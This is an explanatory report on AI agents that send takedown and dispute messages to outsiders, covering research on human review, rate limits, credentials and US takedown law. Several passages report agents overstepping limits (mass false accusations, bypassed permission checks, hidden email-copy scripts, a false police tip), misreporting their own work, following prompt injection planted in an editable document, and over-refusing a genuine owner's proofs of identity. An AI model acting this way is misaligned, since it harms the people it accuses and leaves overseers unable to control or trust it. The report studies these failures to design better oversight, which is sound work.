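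In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner said that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews, and told Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and other people too, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. The emergency was fictional. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", and Haman is the villain of the Book of Esther. If the researcher had used an ordinary name, the message could have accused a real person of a serious threat.

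Ash also exposed people when no attacker was involved. It named six researchers without their consent in an account it published about its first week of sending emails.

The agents also refused many requests. One wouldn't broadcast a fake system update that carried hidden instructions for other agents, and it rejected more than 14 versions of a message with invented administrator tags. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher insisted nobody would be hurt. The agent Jarvis had given away a bank account number, but it refused to alter the number in the stored email.

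Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked his claim by asking the Discord account that an impostor would have controlled. They also dismissed every other proof of identity he offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts couldn't have convinced them. The boot reseller might have as much trouble persuading an agent that it had reported the wrong shop.

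Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each, so they give no failure rates. People prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents seldom acted on their own initiative, even when their owners told them to, partly because the scheduling software was faulty. The study is therefore much better evidence of what a stranger can get an agent to do than of what an agent does when left alone.

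### Reports to the police and the press

Developers have tested whether models contact outsiders on their own initiative. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4 discovered serious wrongdoing by its user. When the model could run commands and its instructions told it to "take initiative", it often locked the user out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

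That is a serious problem even if reporting crimes is good. For example, the shoemaker's agent could report the reseller's lawful shop to the police as a counterfeiting ring.

The results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, did better than Sonnet 4.6 on "self-initiated risky behavior", a broader category than contacting outsiders. Anthropic also monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that in rare cases Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, and a few in which it launched helper agents with the permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

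Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely report that it had finished a task. But it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. The researcher who used an owner's name exploited the same weakness in Ash.

Agents have also contacted real authorities. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 9, 2026 disclosure that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. For outsiders, these incidents are more worrying than test results, because real officials received the messages and Anthropic knows its models better than any client does.

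The UK's AI Security Institute revealed that an agent had sent malicious files to real people during a safety test, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covers a user's claim that ChatGPT wrote to the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and the user could easily have approved the email without reading it closely.

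An incident at OpenAI shows how an agent can lose track of its task. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, describes a research model that, during training, was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system summarised the conversation to save space. The agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it didn't find one, it wrote scripts to add a hidden, unauthorised recipient to outgoing emails, and in its reasoning it called that recipient an "attacker".

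The agent carried on even after it saw the real task again. OpenAI says the scripts never ran and no email went out. A dispute can last for months, so an agent handling one will probably also have to work from summaries of earlier messages.

### Why the messages are hard to take back

Many of these agents began with a legitimate goal and pursued it further than anyone had authorised. MJ Rathbun was meant to get code accepted, and when a maintainer refused, the agent turned on the maintainer. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 also bypassed checks to finish the user's task, not for any purpose of its own. If the shoemaker tells her agent to get the reseller's shop offline and the host refuses, the agent could write to the reseller's payment company, wholesaler and customers. Even if she withdrew her complaint to the host, the wholesaler would still remember that someone called the reseller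 a counterfeiter, and she may not know that the agent had contacted the wholesaler.

Language models also invent plausible details to fill gaps in the evidence. Suppose the agent invents three customers and tells the payment company that they received fake boots. The payment company can't easily disprove this, and the reseller may never see the letter. By the time someone notices the error, the payment company may have closed the reseller's account, and other companies may have acted on that decision. As the Ars Technica article showed, another AI system can add new inventions to the old ones, and each copy then needs its own correction.

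An agent's statement that it has fixed a mistake isn't enough proof either. A researcher in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its email setup and said the secret was gone. Its owner lost the use of the agent's email and found the message still in the online mailbox.

A reply can also contain instructions meant for the agent. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its operator's orders and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut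 down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server.

Takedown and dispute agents are especially exposed to hidden instructions, because much of what they read comes from the people they are acting against. A fraudster could hide a line in a web page telling the agent to close the case or hand over its evidence, which might include the names of victims who complained. Nobody can take back evidence once the fraudster has read it. If the instruction gets into the agent's memory, it can also affect later cases. Ash even sent the link to its constitution to another agent without anyone asking it to.

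Newer models don't always resist these attacks better. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat easier to manipulate than Opus 4.7, although its additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. The company later reported that Mythos 5.1 resisted such attacks better than any of its other models so far on an outside benchmark.

Two automated systems can also keep answering each other. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a question. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens, perhaps 45,000 words. They had also begun designing a system for coordinating agents without being asked. The researcher started this loop deliberately. An earlier loop had alarmed the agents' owner, but it turned out that a user was prompting them every few messages.

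The messages cost little to generate, but in a legal dispute the delay could be expensive. Suppose the shop that owes the shoemaker money also uses an agent, and the two agents spend a month exchanging polite emails about split soles. The shop's owner sees the emails and assumes the dispute is being handled. The deadline for answering the court claim then passes, and the shoemaker gets a default judgment, which only a court can set aside.

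Finally, an agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of messages. An employee who misreads a rule may send a few bad notices before a colleague catches the error, but an agent can send 2,000 in an afternoon. If a person needs five minutes to withdraw each notice, withdrawing them all takes about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The agent could send the withdrawals itself, but some of the sites would have moved or closed by then.

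This also makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 notices a week. If 1% of them are wrong for unrelated reasons, it sends about 20 bad notices every week. If instead there is a 1% chance each week that a faulty rule spoils the whole batch, the long-run average is also 20 a week, but most weeks have none and about one week every two years has 2,000. An operator that tested the agent for three months would probably see nothing wrong.

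### From tests to ordinary use

Takedown services differ from MJ Rathbun, an agent that could choose its own targets, publish whatever it liked and rewrite the file that described its character. An agent that can only fill in one platform's complaint form may file a false report, but it can't start a blog. A commercial operator also has customers to lose and can be sued by name, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and had no customers.

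Tests exaggerate some risks. Anthropic's 2025 scenarios combined flagrant wrongdoing with an instruction to be bold, and the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* were trying to cause trouble. Their software was also immature, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

The most damaging failures in that study involved agents that used Kimi K2.5, but the study doesn't show that a better model would solve the problem, because the researchers didn't try the same attacks on every agent. Doug and Mira, which used Claude, also carried out most of a stranger's requests to list, create and transfer files.

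But tests leave out other risks. Fraudsters and debtors have more to gain from deceiving an agent than researchers do, and they can keep trying for months. Commercial agents also send far more messages than the six in the study. At a rate of 0.01%, the upper limit in Anthropic's monitoring, a million outputs would contain 100 cases of a model working around its restrictions. That rate comes from the company's own use of its model and excludes anything the monitoring missed, so it may be too high or too low for an agent that negotiates refunds.

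Surveys don't establish what agents do to outsiders when nobody is watching. Cross reports that nearly half of the professionals surveyed by Salt Security, a security company, had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. But that figure combines suspected actions with confirmed ones, and it doesn't separate internal mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, from actions against outsiders, such as accusing a stranger of a crime.

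The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to how often agents harm outsiders, because an incident usually becomes known only if the outsider notices it and works out that an agent was responsible. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to do both. He had experimented with AI agents, recognised the account as one straight away, and had time to write a reply the same day. A reseller who loses his payment account after an anonymous complaint may never find out that an agent sent it.

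## Where should a person review the agent's work, and does review help?

A person can check all or some of an agent's messages, before or after they go out. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw agents in at least four ways: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Takedown and dispute services also use different arrangements, each of which misses different mistakes. Alethea's clients submit every request themselves, Garfield's clients approve each step, and Doppel's analysts mostly see the cases its software is unsure about.

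### Approving every message

If a person must approve each message before the agent sends it, any mistake they recognise can be stopped before it affects an outsider. This works well for mistakes that are visible on the screen, such as a notice about an empty page or a threat the client never wanted to make. It does much less to protect the boot reseller, because the proof that his boots are genuine isn't on his website.

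Reviewers also stop reading requests closely after seeing many harmless ones, which engineers call approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a research company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

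An automated check built into Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this comparison to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why they got worse during a session, since the stakes were equally low throughout. The result for the automated check may not carry over to takedown requests, because the text of a dangerous command usually shows what it would destroy, while a report against the reseller looks the same whether or not his boots are genuine.

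Results were similar for everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Among them, 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport. Some may have welcomed the call even though they hadn't asked for it, but the airport employee who has to answer has no say in the approval.

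Another group in the experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were later asked under those rules to approve actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67%. Yan couldn't tell why they approved so many, but "ask" clearly didn't protect them much. People in every group reported feeling in control.

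Some users turn off the agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different one, not because they spotted a danger. Still, the shoemaker would probably think harder about one weekly plan that lists whom the agent may write to and what it may ask for than about 200 separate notices. But she would approve the plan before the agent found specific targets, such as the reseller.

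### What the reviewer gets to see

Better evidence helps reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent then asks to send a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the full invoice data.

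| What the volunteers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

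Giving people more information produced most of the improvement. Organising it better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the requests were forbidden, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and people probably look harder when they keep finding problems. Even so, the volunteers with the best display approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

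*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw, one-line command. A takedown agent could likewise ask the shoemaker only, "Report suspected fraud to registrar?" The request would be more useful if the agent also told her that it found no page collecting passwords, that nobody has asked the seller where he got the boots, and that the registrar may suspend the whole domain and its email.

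Reviewers often don't know they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the code passed the basic tests provided. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

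Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code, but a quick review was still a bad sign. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For takedown requests, this suggests hiring reviewers who know trademark law and the wholesale trade, even if they have never used an agent.

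An obvious failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. An operator could keep its reviewers alert by adding cases it knows are false to their queue, though these samples are too small to show how often it would need to do so. The planted cases would also let the operator measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which few operators seem to know.

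A clearer display can make people too sure of their judgements. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display of an agent's steps on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their final judgements weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A well-written justification attached to a takedown request could easily reassure a reviewer in the same way.

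### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

An operator can save reviewers' time by showing them only the cases in which the agent has low confidence. This catches mistakes when the evidence conflicts and the agent's confidence score reflects the conflict, but reviewers never see the mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 requests, of which 100 are wrong, and a person reviews only the requests in which the agent has low confidence. If those include 30 of the wrong ones, a perfect reviewer would stop all 30, and the other 70 would go out. A reviewer who caught only 40% of the 30, roughly the share of silent faults that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, would stop 12, and 88 wrong requests would go out.

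Yan found a similar problem when testing software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" applies to every tool that can delete. The software failed to block 14% of the tools that such rules should have stopped. Having a person review the low-confidence cases could reduce that to 11% at best, because only 3 of the 120 tools scored below the confidence threshold.

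Sending people the right cases to review isn't enough either. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model automatically allowed eight requested actions and sent participants the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

Operators sometimes have other models review the agent's work instead of a person. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges from seven families was worth only about two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same errors.

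### Checking a sample afterwards

To find the agent's confident mistakes, an operator has to check some of the messages that nobody reviewed. Suppose it sends 100,000 messages, checks 300 at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the messages were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the operator can rule out error rates much above 1%, but not a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 wrong messages.

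If a random sample of *n* messages contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*. To lower that rate to 0.1%, or 100 wrong messages in 100,000, the operator would have to check about 3,000 messages without finding an error.

This arithmetic assumes that the checker recognises every mistake. If the checker catches only 40% of them, the error rate could still be about 2.5% after a clean sample of 300, or 2,500 wrong messages in 100,000. Thorough checks are therefore worth the time. Checking 300 messages for ten minutes each takes 50 hours, while glancing at all 100,000 for 33 seconds each would take more than 900. In ten minutes, a checker can compare upload dates or ask the seller for an invoice.

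A simple random sample is a poor way to check rare but serious actions. If 1% of the messages went to registrars, a sample of 300 would contain about three of those messages. The operator should sample each remedy separately, and it may want to check every report to a registrar. It should also sample messages from every day, because a faulty rule can affect only one day's batch.

The checker needs the log of what the agent did as well as the agent's summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared programming agents' logs with their reports and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to describe something closer to the plan than what it had done. A checker who read only a takedown agent's report might not learn that the agent had also written to the reseller's wholesaler.

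Sampling finds a mistake only after the message has gone out. It helps the reseller only if the operator then withdraws the request and tells everyone who received it. If the operator doesn't, sampling helps only people targeted by later requests.

### Limits and delays

Some controls don't require a person to review individual messages. A rate limit, for example, caps how many messages the agent can send in an hour. Suppose a faulty rule starts producing bad notices at 9 a.m. and someone discovers the problem at noon. Without a limit, the agent might have sent 2,000 notices by then, and withdrawing them at five minutes each would take about 167 hours. With a limit of 40 an hour, it would have sent 120, which would take ten hours to withdraw.

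A rate limit doesn't stop a single wrong notice, such as the one against the reseller. It also slows the agent when a fraudster puts up 500 fake pages overnight, so somebody has to be available to raise the limit.

The operator can also restrict what the agent may ask for. If the software around the model blocks every message to a registrar, the agent can't ask a registrar to suspend the reseller's domain, but it can still send his web host a mistaken notice about his photographs.

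Such a restriction should cover the accusation as well as the recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when a person refuses permission. This is useful when a programming agent can do its work without opening a private file. But if the shoemaker refuses to let her agent report the reseller to the registrar, the agent shouldn't be able to send the same accusation to the reseller's payment company.

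A delay holds each message in a queue, where a person or a program can still cancel it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. The delay has to come before sending, because nobody can reliably recall an email that has arrived. It helps when a problem shows up quickly, such as when the client changes her mind, 300 nearly identical notices pile up, or the site's owner removes the page. The agent can check whether the page is still up by reopening it just before sending.

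If an agent holds its takedown requests in a queue for an hour and no person or program checks them, it makes the same mistakes an hour later. During that hour, a fake bank page can keep collecting passwords.

### Reviewers who can only take the blame

A reviewer who has no real chance of catching mistakes may still be blamed for them. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system may take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

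Suppose an employee of a takedown company has to approve 400 requests in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds to look at a screenshot and the model's justification for each one. When a reseller complains about a request she approved, the company finds her name on the case and gives her a warning. It may then see no need to fix the software, so such a brief check could leave the next reseller worse off than no review at all.

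*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studies how scientists in a computational biology laboratory oversee agents. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, it identifies four things a person needs to oversee an agent: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of its actions, control over it, and the chance to step in in time. The employee has some control because she can reject a request, but she has very little of the other three.

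Long use of automation may make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the skills oversight requires, because people get less practice at the work itself. It is a position paper that draws on research from other fields, and nobody seems to have measured this loss of skill in takedown analysts. But the risk is plausible for analysts who used to classify every suspicious site and now mostly confirm a model's classifications.

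Mitchell and colleagues also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. An operator could therefore hide the model's label on some cases until the analyst has chosen one. That would keep analysts in practice, and the operator could look for mistakes in the cases where the analyst and the model disagree.

### Which actions need which check

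Operators can't review everything carefully, so they have to decide which actions a person should review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends stronger checks for actions with more impact, and lists messages to outsiders among the actions that need an explicit rule. It also recommends that agents prefer steps that people can undo, such as writing a draft.

It makes sense to sort a takedown or dispute agent's actions by how hard they are to undo, how broad their reach is and how much they affect outsiders. The table applies this to the shoemaker's agent and assumes an ordinary suspected fake shop with no sign of password theft.

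| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who or what a mistake affects | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a screenshot of the reseller's page | Yes | Only the client's files | A log entry |
| Ask the internet provider to refund $180 | Mostly, by withdrawing the claim | One company that has its own records | The client approves the grounds once |
| Ask the reseller where he bought the boots | Mostly, by apologising | A few minutes of his time | A short delay and sampling |
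| Ask a search engine to remove one link | Usually, if the reseller finds out | Some of his visitors | A longer delay and heavier sampling |
| Send his host a notice about the photographs | Only the host can restore them | His product pages | A person approves it with the evidence in view |
| Report his domain to the registrar | Only the registrar or registry can restore it | His whole site and its email | A specialist approves it after finding direct evidence of fraud |
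| Tell his wholesaler that he sells fakes | No | His reputation and his supply of boots | The agent may not send it |

In most of these rows the agent has the same suspicion about the same shop, but a mistake harms the reseller far more near the bottom of the table. The least harmful action, asking him about the boots, is also the most likely to produce the invoice that clears him. The question would warn a real fraudster, so the agent should skip it if it finds a page collecting passwords.

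An operator also has to consider the agent's actions against the same person together. The agent could send ten small requests about the reseller, each to a different search engine or marketplace, and each might pass a light check. Together they could remove most of his customers. The forbidden file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was hard to spot for the same reason, because the volunteers had to judge one step when the problem lay in several steps together. Once an agent has acted against somebody, its next action against that person should need a stronger check.

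### What public documents reveal about these checks

Clients may have trouble finding out which checks an agent goes through. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents. These were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

Shi and DiFranzo follow an action through seven stages, which the reseller's case can illustrate:

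1. Permission: the shoemaker authorises the agent to report fake shops.
2. Action: the agent sends a notice to the reseller's host.
3. Trace: the operator keeps a record that connects the notice to her instructions and the evidence.
4. Checkpoint: somebody or something can stop the notice before it goes out.
5. Validation: a checker examines the case using evidence that the agent didn't rely on, such as a list of the wholesaler's customers.
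6. Recovery: the operator withdraws a mistaken notice and asks the host to restore the photographs.
7. Contestation: the reseller can challenge the notice and get somebody to review it.

All seven have to apply to the same action. If an operator has a complaints address but can't connect the reseller's complaint to the notice about his photographs, the reseller still can't get that notice reviewed.

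The audit found that the documents covered what agents can do much better than how anyone can stop or correct them.

| What Shi and DiFranzo looked for | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Where the checkpoints are | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
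| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from work on a particular agent. Thirty documents clearly showed that agents could affect third parties, but they rarely explained how a third party could object.

These numbers can't show how many agents lack such safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo picked the documents by hand, favouring those with a lot of technical detail, and one person did the main coding. A document counted as clear only if it gave specifics, and many others mentioned human review or rollback without details of when or how it happened. Companies may also have controls they don't publish.

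Most of the sample is research papers, and a paper about how well an agent fills in forms has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the other 17 documents showed the same pattern. Traces were clearly visible in nine, checkpoints in one and recovery in none. Seventeen is a small number, but anyone buying a takedown service has good reason to ask about the last four stages before signing.

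### What recipients and affected parties need

The web host that receives a takedown request must decide whether to trust it, and the reseller must find out whom to answer. Neither needs the agent's full log, which might expose the client's private data or the names of fraud victims. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need to know only which action concerned them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

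Every message should name the company that operates the agent and the client it acts for, and disclose that software sent it. A name such as "Brand Protection Team" isn't enough, because a reseller who receives the message can't complain to a company he can't identify. If a client is at risk from the person she is reporting, the operator can give its own address instead of hers.

A name is also easy to fake. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher took over an agent called Ash by copying its owner's display name. A delegated credential is harder to fake. It is a digital document in which the client states which operator may act for her, what it may do and until when. She signs it with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the document.

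The shoemaker's credential might let the operator report copies of her photographs to web hosts until the end of March. A registrar that received a fraud report with this credential could see that she hadn't authorised the report. She could also cancel the credential early, but this would work only if recipients check a current list of cancellations. Shi and DiFranzo cite a similar 2025 proposal by South and colleagues, in which an agent's authority is limited in scope, open to audit and revocable.

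Credentials would make some frauds harder. The Dog Book alleges that someone used its name to send Meta six copyright notices against its own posts. If Meta had required a credential linked to The Dog Book's verified account, the sender would also have needed to steal a key. But recipients would have to agree on a format and check the credentials, which a small web host might not do. They would also need another route for people who send only one notice and have no key.

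A valid credential proves only that the client gave permission. The shoemaker can sign hers in good faith and still be wrong about the reseller, and a dishonest client can sign one too. A host that treated the credential as evidence of infringement would make wrongful removals easier.

Each action also needs a number that appears in the message, the operator's log and any notice the affected party receives. When an operator reports the same page to several companies, all the reports should carry the same number. After itch.io removed the disputed fan page, itch.io's host closed the case but its registrar didn't. With a shared number, BrandShield or either company could more easily have matched the two reports and closed both. The operator should keep the record long enough for somebody to discover the damage, which may take weeks if a page has disappeared from search results without notice.

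Finally, the message should say how to reach a person who can withdraw the request. The reseller shouldn't need an account with the operator or a copy of the agent's instructions to do so. An agent can sort the replies, but it shouldn't be the only one to judge them. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents dismissed every proof of identity that a stranger offered.

Fraudsters will complain too, so a complaint shouldn't automatically halt a report about a page that is stealing passwords. Answering complaints also costs money, though perhaps not very much. If 1,000 of an operator's 100,000 messages are wrong and one in ten of the people affected complains, the operator has 100 justified complaints. Reading them at half an hour each takes 50 hours, the same as reviewing the sample of 300. The sample might contain only three mistakes, while each of these complaints concerns a real one. A reseller who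 complains can also attach an invoice that a reviewer couldn't have found on his website.

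## What must the sender of a takedown request believe, and what if it is false?

The boot reseller can send the operator his invoice and ask it to withdraw a mistaken notice. If the operator refuses, or the reseller has already lost a month's sales, he may want to sue. US copyright law lets him claim damages from the sender of a false takedown notice only if the sender knew it was false. The sender's knowledge is hard to prove even when the sender is a person, and courts haven't decided how anyone could prove it about an AI agent.

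Suppose the shoemaker's agent wrongly tells the reseller's host that his product photographs are copies of hers. He took them himself, and nobody at the operator looked at his site before the agent sent the notice.

### Good faith, perjury and section 512(f)

The sender of a copyright notice must state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law allows the use. Under the U.S. Code, the penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the owner, not to the accusation of infringement.

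The shoemaker authorised the operator, so nobody commits perjury when her agent wrongly accuses the reseller. A stranger who sends a notice in somebody else's name risks a perjury charge, although the risk may be small. The law professor Goldman wrote in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* that he knew of no perjury prosecutions over takedown notices in the law's first 23 years. The reseller has to swear to more than his accuser does, because his counter-notice must state under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake.

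Section 512(f) deals with the accusation. Any person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes is liable for the resulting damages, including lawyers' fees. To win, the reseller has to prove that:

- the notice wrongly claimed that his photographs infringed;
- the false claim was important enough to affect the host's decision;
- the sender knew it was false;
- the host relied on it and removed the photographs;
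- the removal harmed him.

"Any person" can include both the operator and the client. The harm can be small, and courts have accepted costs that a small business might well incur. *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos* (Goldman, 2025) describes a case in which the target had paid for a website to host his videos, a consultant to prepare counter-notices, and lawyers. The court found these costs enough to go to trial. If the host ignores the notice, the reseller has no claim, however dishonest the sender was.

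### Honest mistakes

Most claims fail on the third item on that list. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a man ran a website that appeared to offer films for download. The association sent notices without trying to download any, and he said there were none. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the association. It held that a sender isn't liable for an unknowing mistake, "even if the copyright owner acted unreasonably in making the mistake."

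Lawyers call this a subjective standard because it depends on what the sender actually believed. An objective standard would depend on what a reasonable sender would have believed. If the shoemaker glances at the reseller's photographs and sincerely believes they are hers, she isn't liable under *Rossi*, even if she could have discovered her mistake by comparing them with her original files for two minutes.

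But she can't protect herself by deliberately avoiding the facts, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. To prove wilful blindness, the reseller would have to show that she believed there was a high probability that his photographs were lawful and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out, not just that she was careless.

### The dancing baby

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal Music, which managed Prince's copyrights, searched YouTube every day for videos in which one of Prince's songs was recognisable and prominent. He included Lenz's in a takedown notice that listed more than 200 videos. Universal's guidelines didn't mention fair use. YouTube removed the video in June and restored it in mid-July, after Lenz found a lawyer and sent a second counter-notice.

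In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2016), Judges Tallman and Smith agreed that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. They reasoned that the law authorises fair use, rather than excusing it as an infringement, so nobody can honestly state that the law doesn't authorise a use without first considering whether it is fair.

The majority left it to a jury to decide whether Universal's review was enough to form a good-faith belief. It added that if an owner does form such a belief, a court can't dispute it, even if the court would have reached the opposite conclusion. Smith, dissenting in part, thought Lenz had already proved her case. In his view, a sender who knows it hasn't considered fair use also knows it has no basis for the accusation, so if the accusation is false, the sender has knowingly made a false accusation.

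The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2017) argued that section 512(f) punishes a false claim that material "is infringing", not a false claim to have considered whether it is, and that both sides had focused on the wrong statement. On this reading, if Lenz's video infringed, Universal owed her nothing, whether or not it had considered fair use. If the video was fair use, she still had to show that Universal knew this or was wilfully blind to it, and its failure to consider fair use might be evidence of wilful blindness. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so both readings remain arguable.

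### A search history and a YouTube video

Recent senders have satisfied *Lenz* with very little, although its standard sounds demanding. In *Shaffer v. Kavarnos* (2025), Judge Karas decided a dispute between two YouTubers in New York. Carolyn Kavarnos had sent notices against twelve of Heather Shaffer's videos in 2022. A year later she said in a video that if anyone used "any amounts" of her material, "I will strike it." Some of her notices complained of bullying as well as copying, and she never sued for infringement.

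The judge didn't find either woman fully credible. But Kavarnos had searched the web for information about fair use, which suggested that she knew of it, and her threat came long after the notices. He found that the evidence fell "just short" of showing that she hadn't considered fair use. He also explained that such claims are difficult because, without direct evidence of what the sender was thinking, a plaintiff has to build one inference on another.

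Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, did no better when it sued under section 512(f). The group had posted clips of council meetings from recordings made by the local public access station. In September 2023 the station sent three notices against fifteen videos, and YouTube temporarily disabled the group's whole account days before a local election.

Chris Wangler, an employee of the station, had read an email about fair use and watched a YouTube video on it. He decided that some of the clips might be fair use and reported only those that reproduced the station's footage without editing or commentary. In August 2026 the judge ruled that no reasonable jury could find that the station had failed to consider fair use (Goldman, *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*). The judge accepted that Wangler's analysis "may have been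 deficient" and held that even a motive of censorship wouldn't matter.

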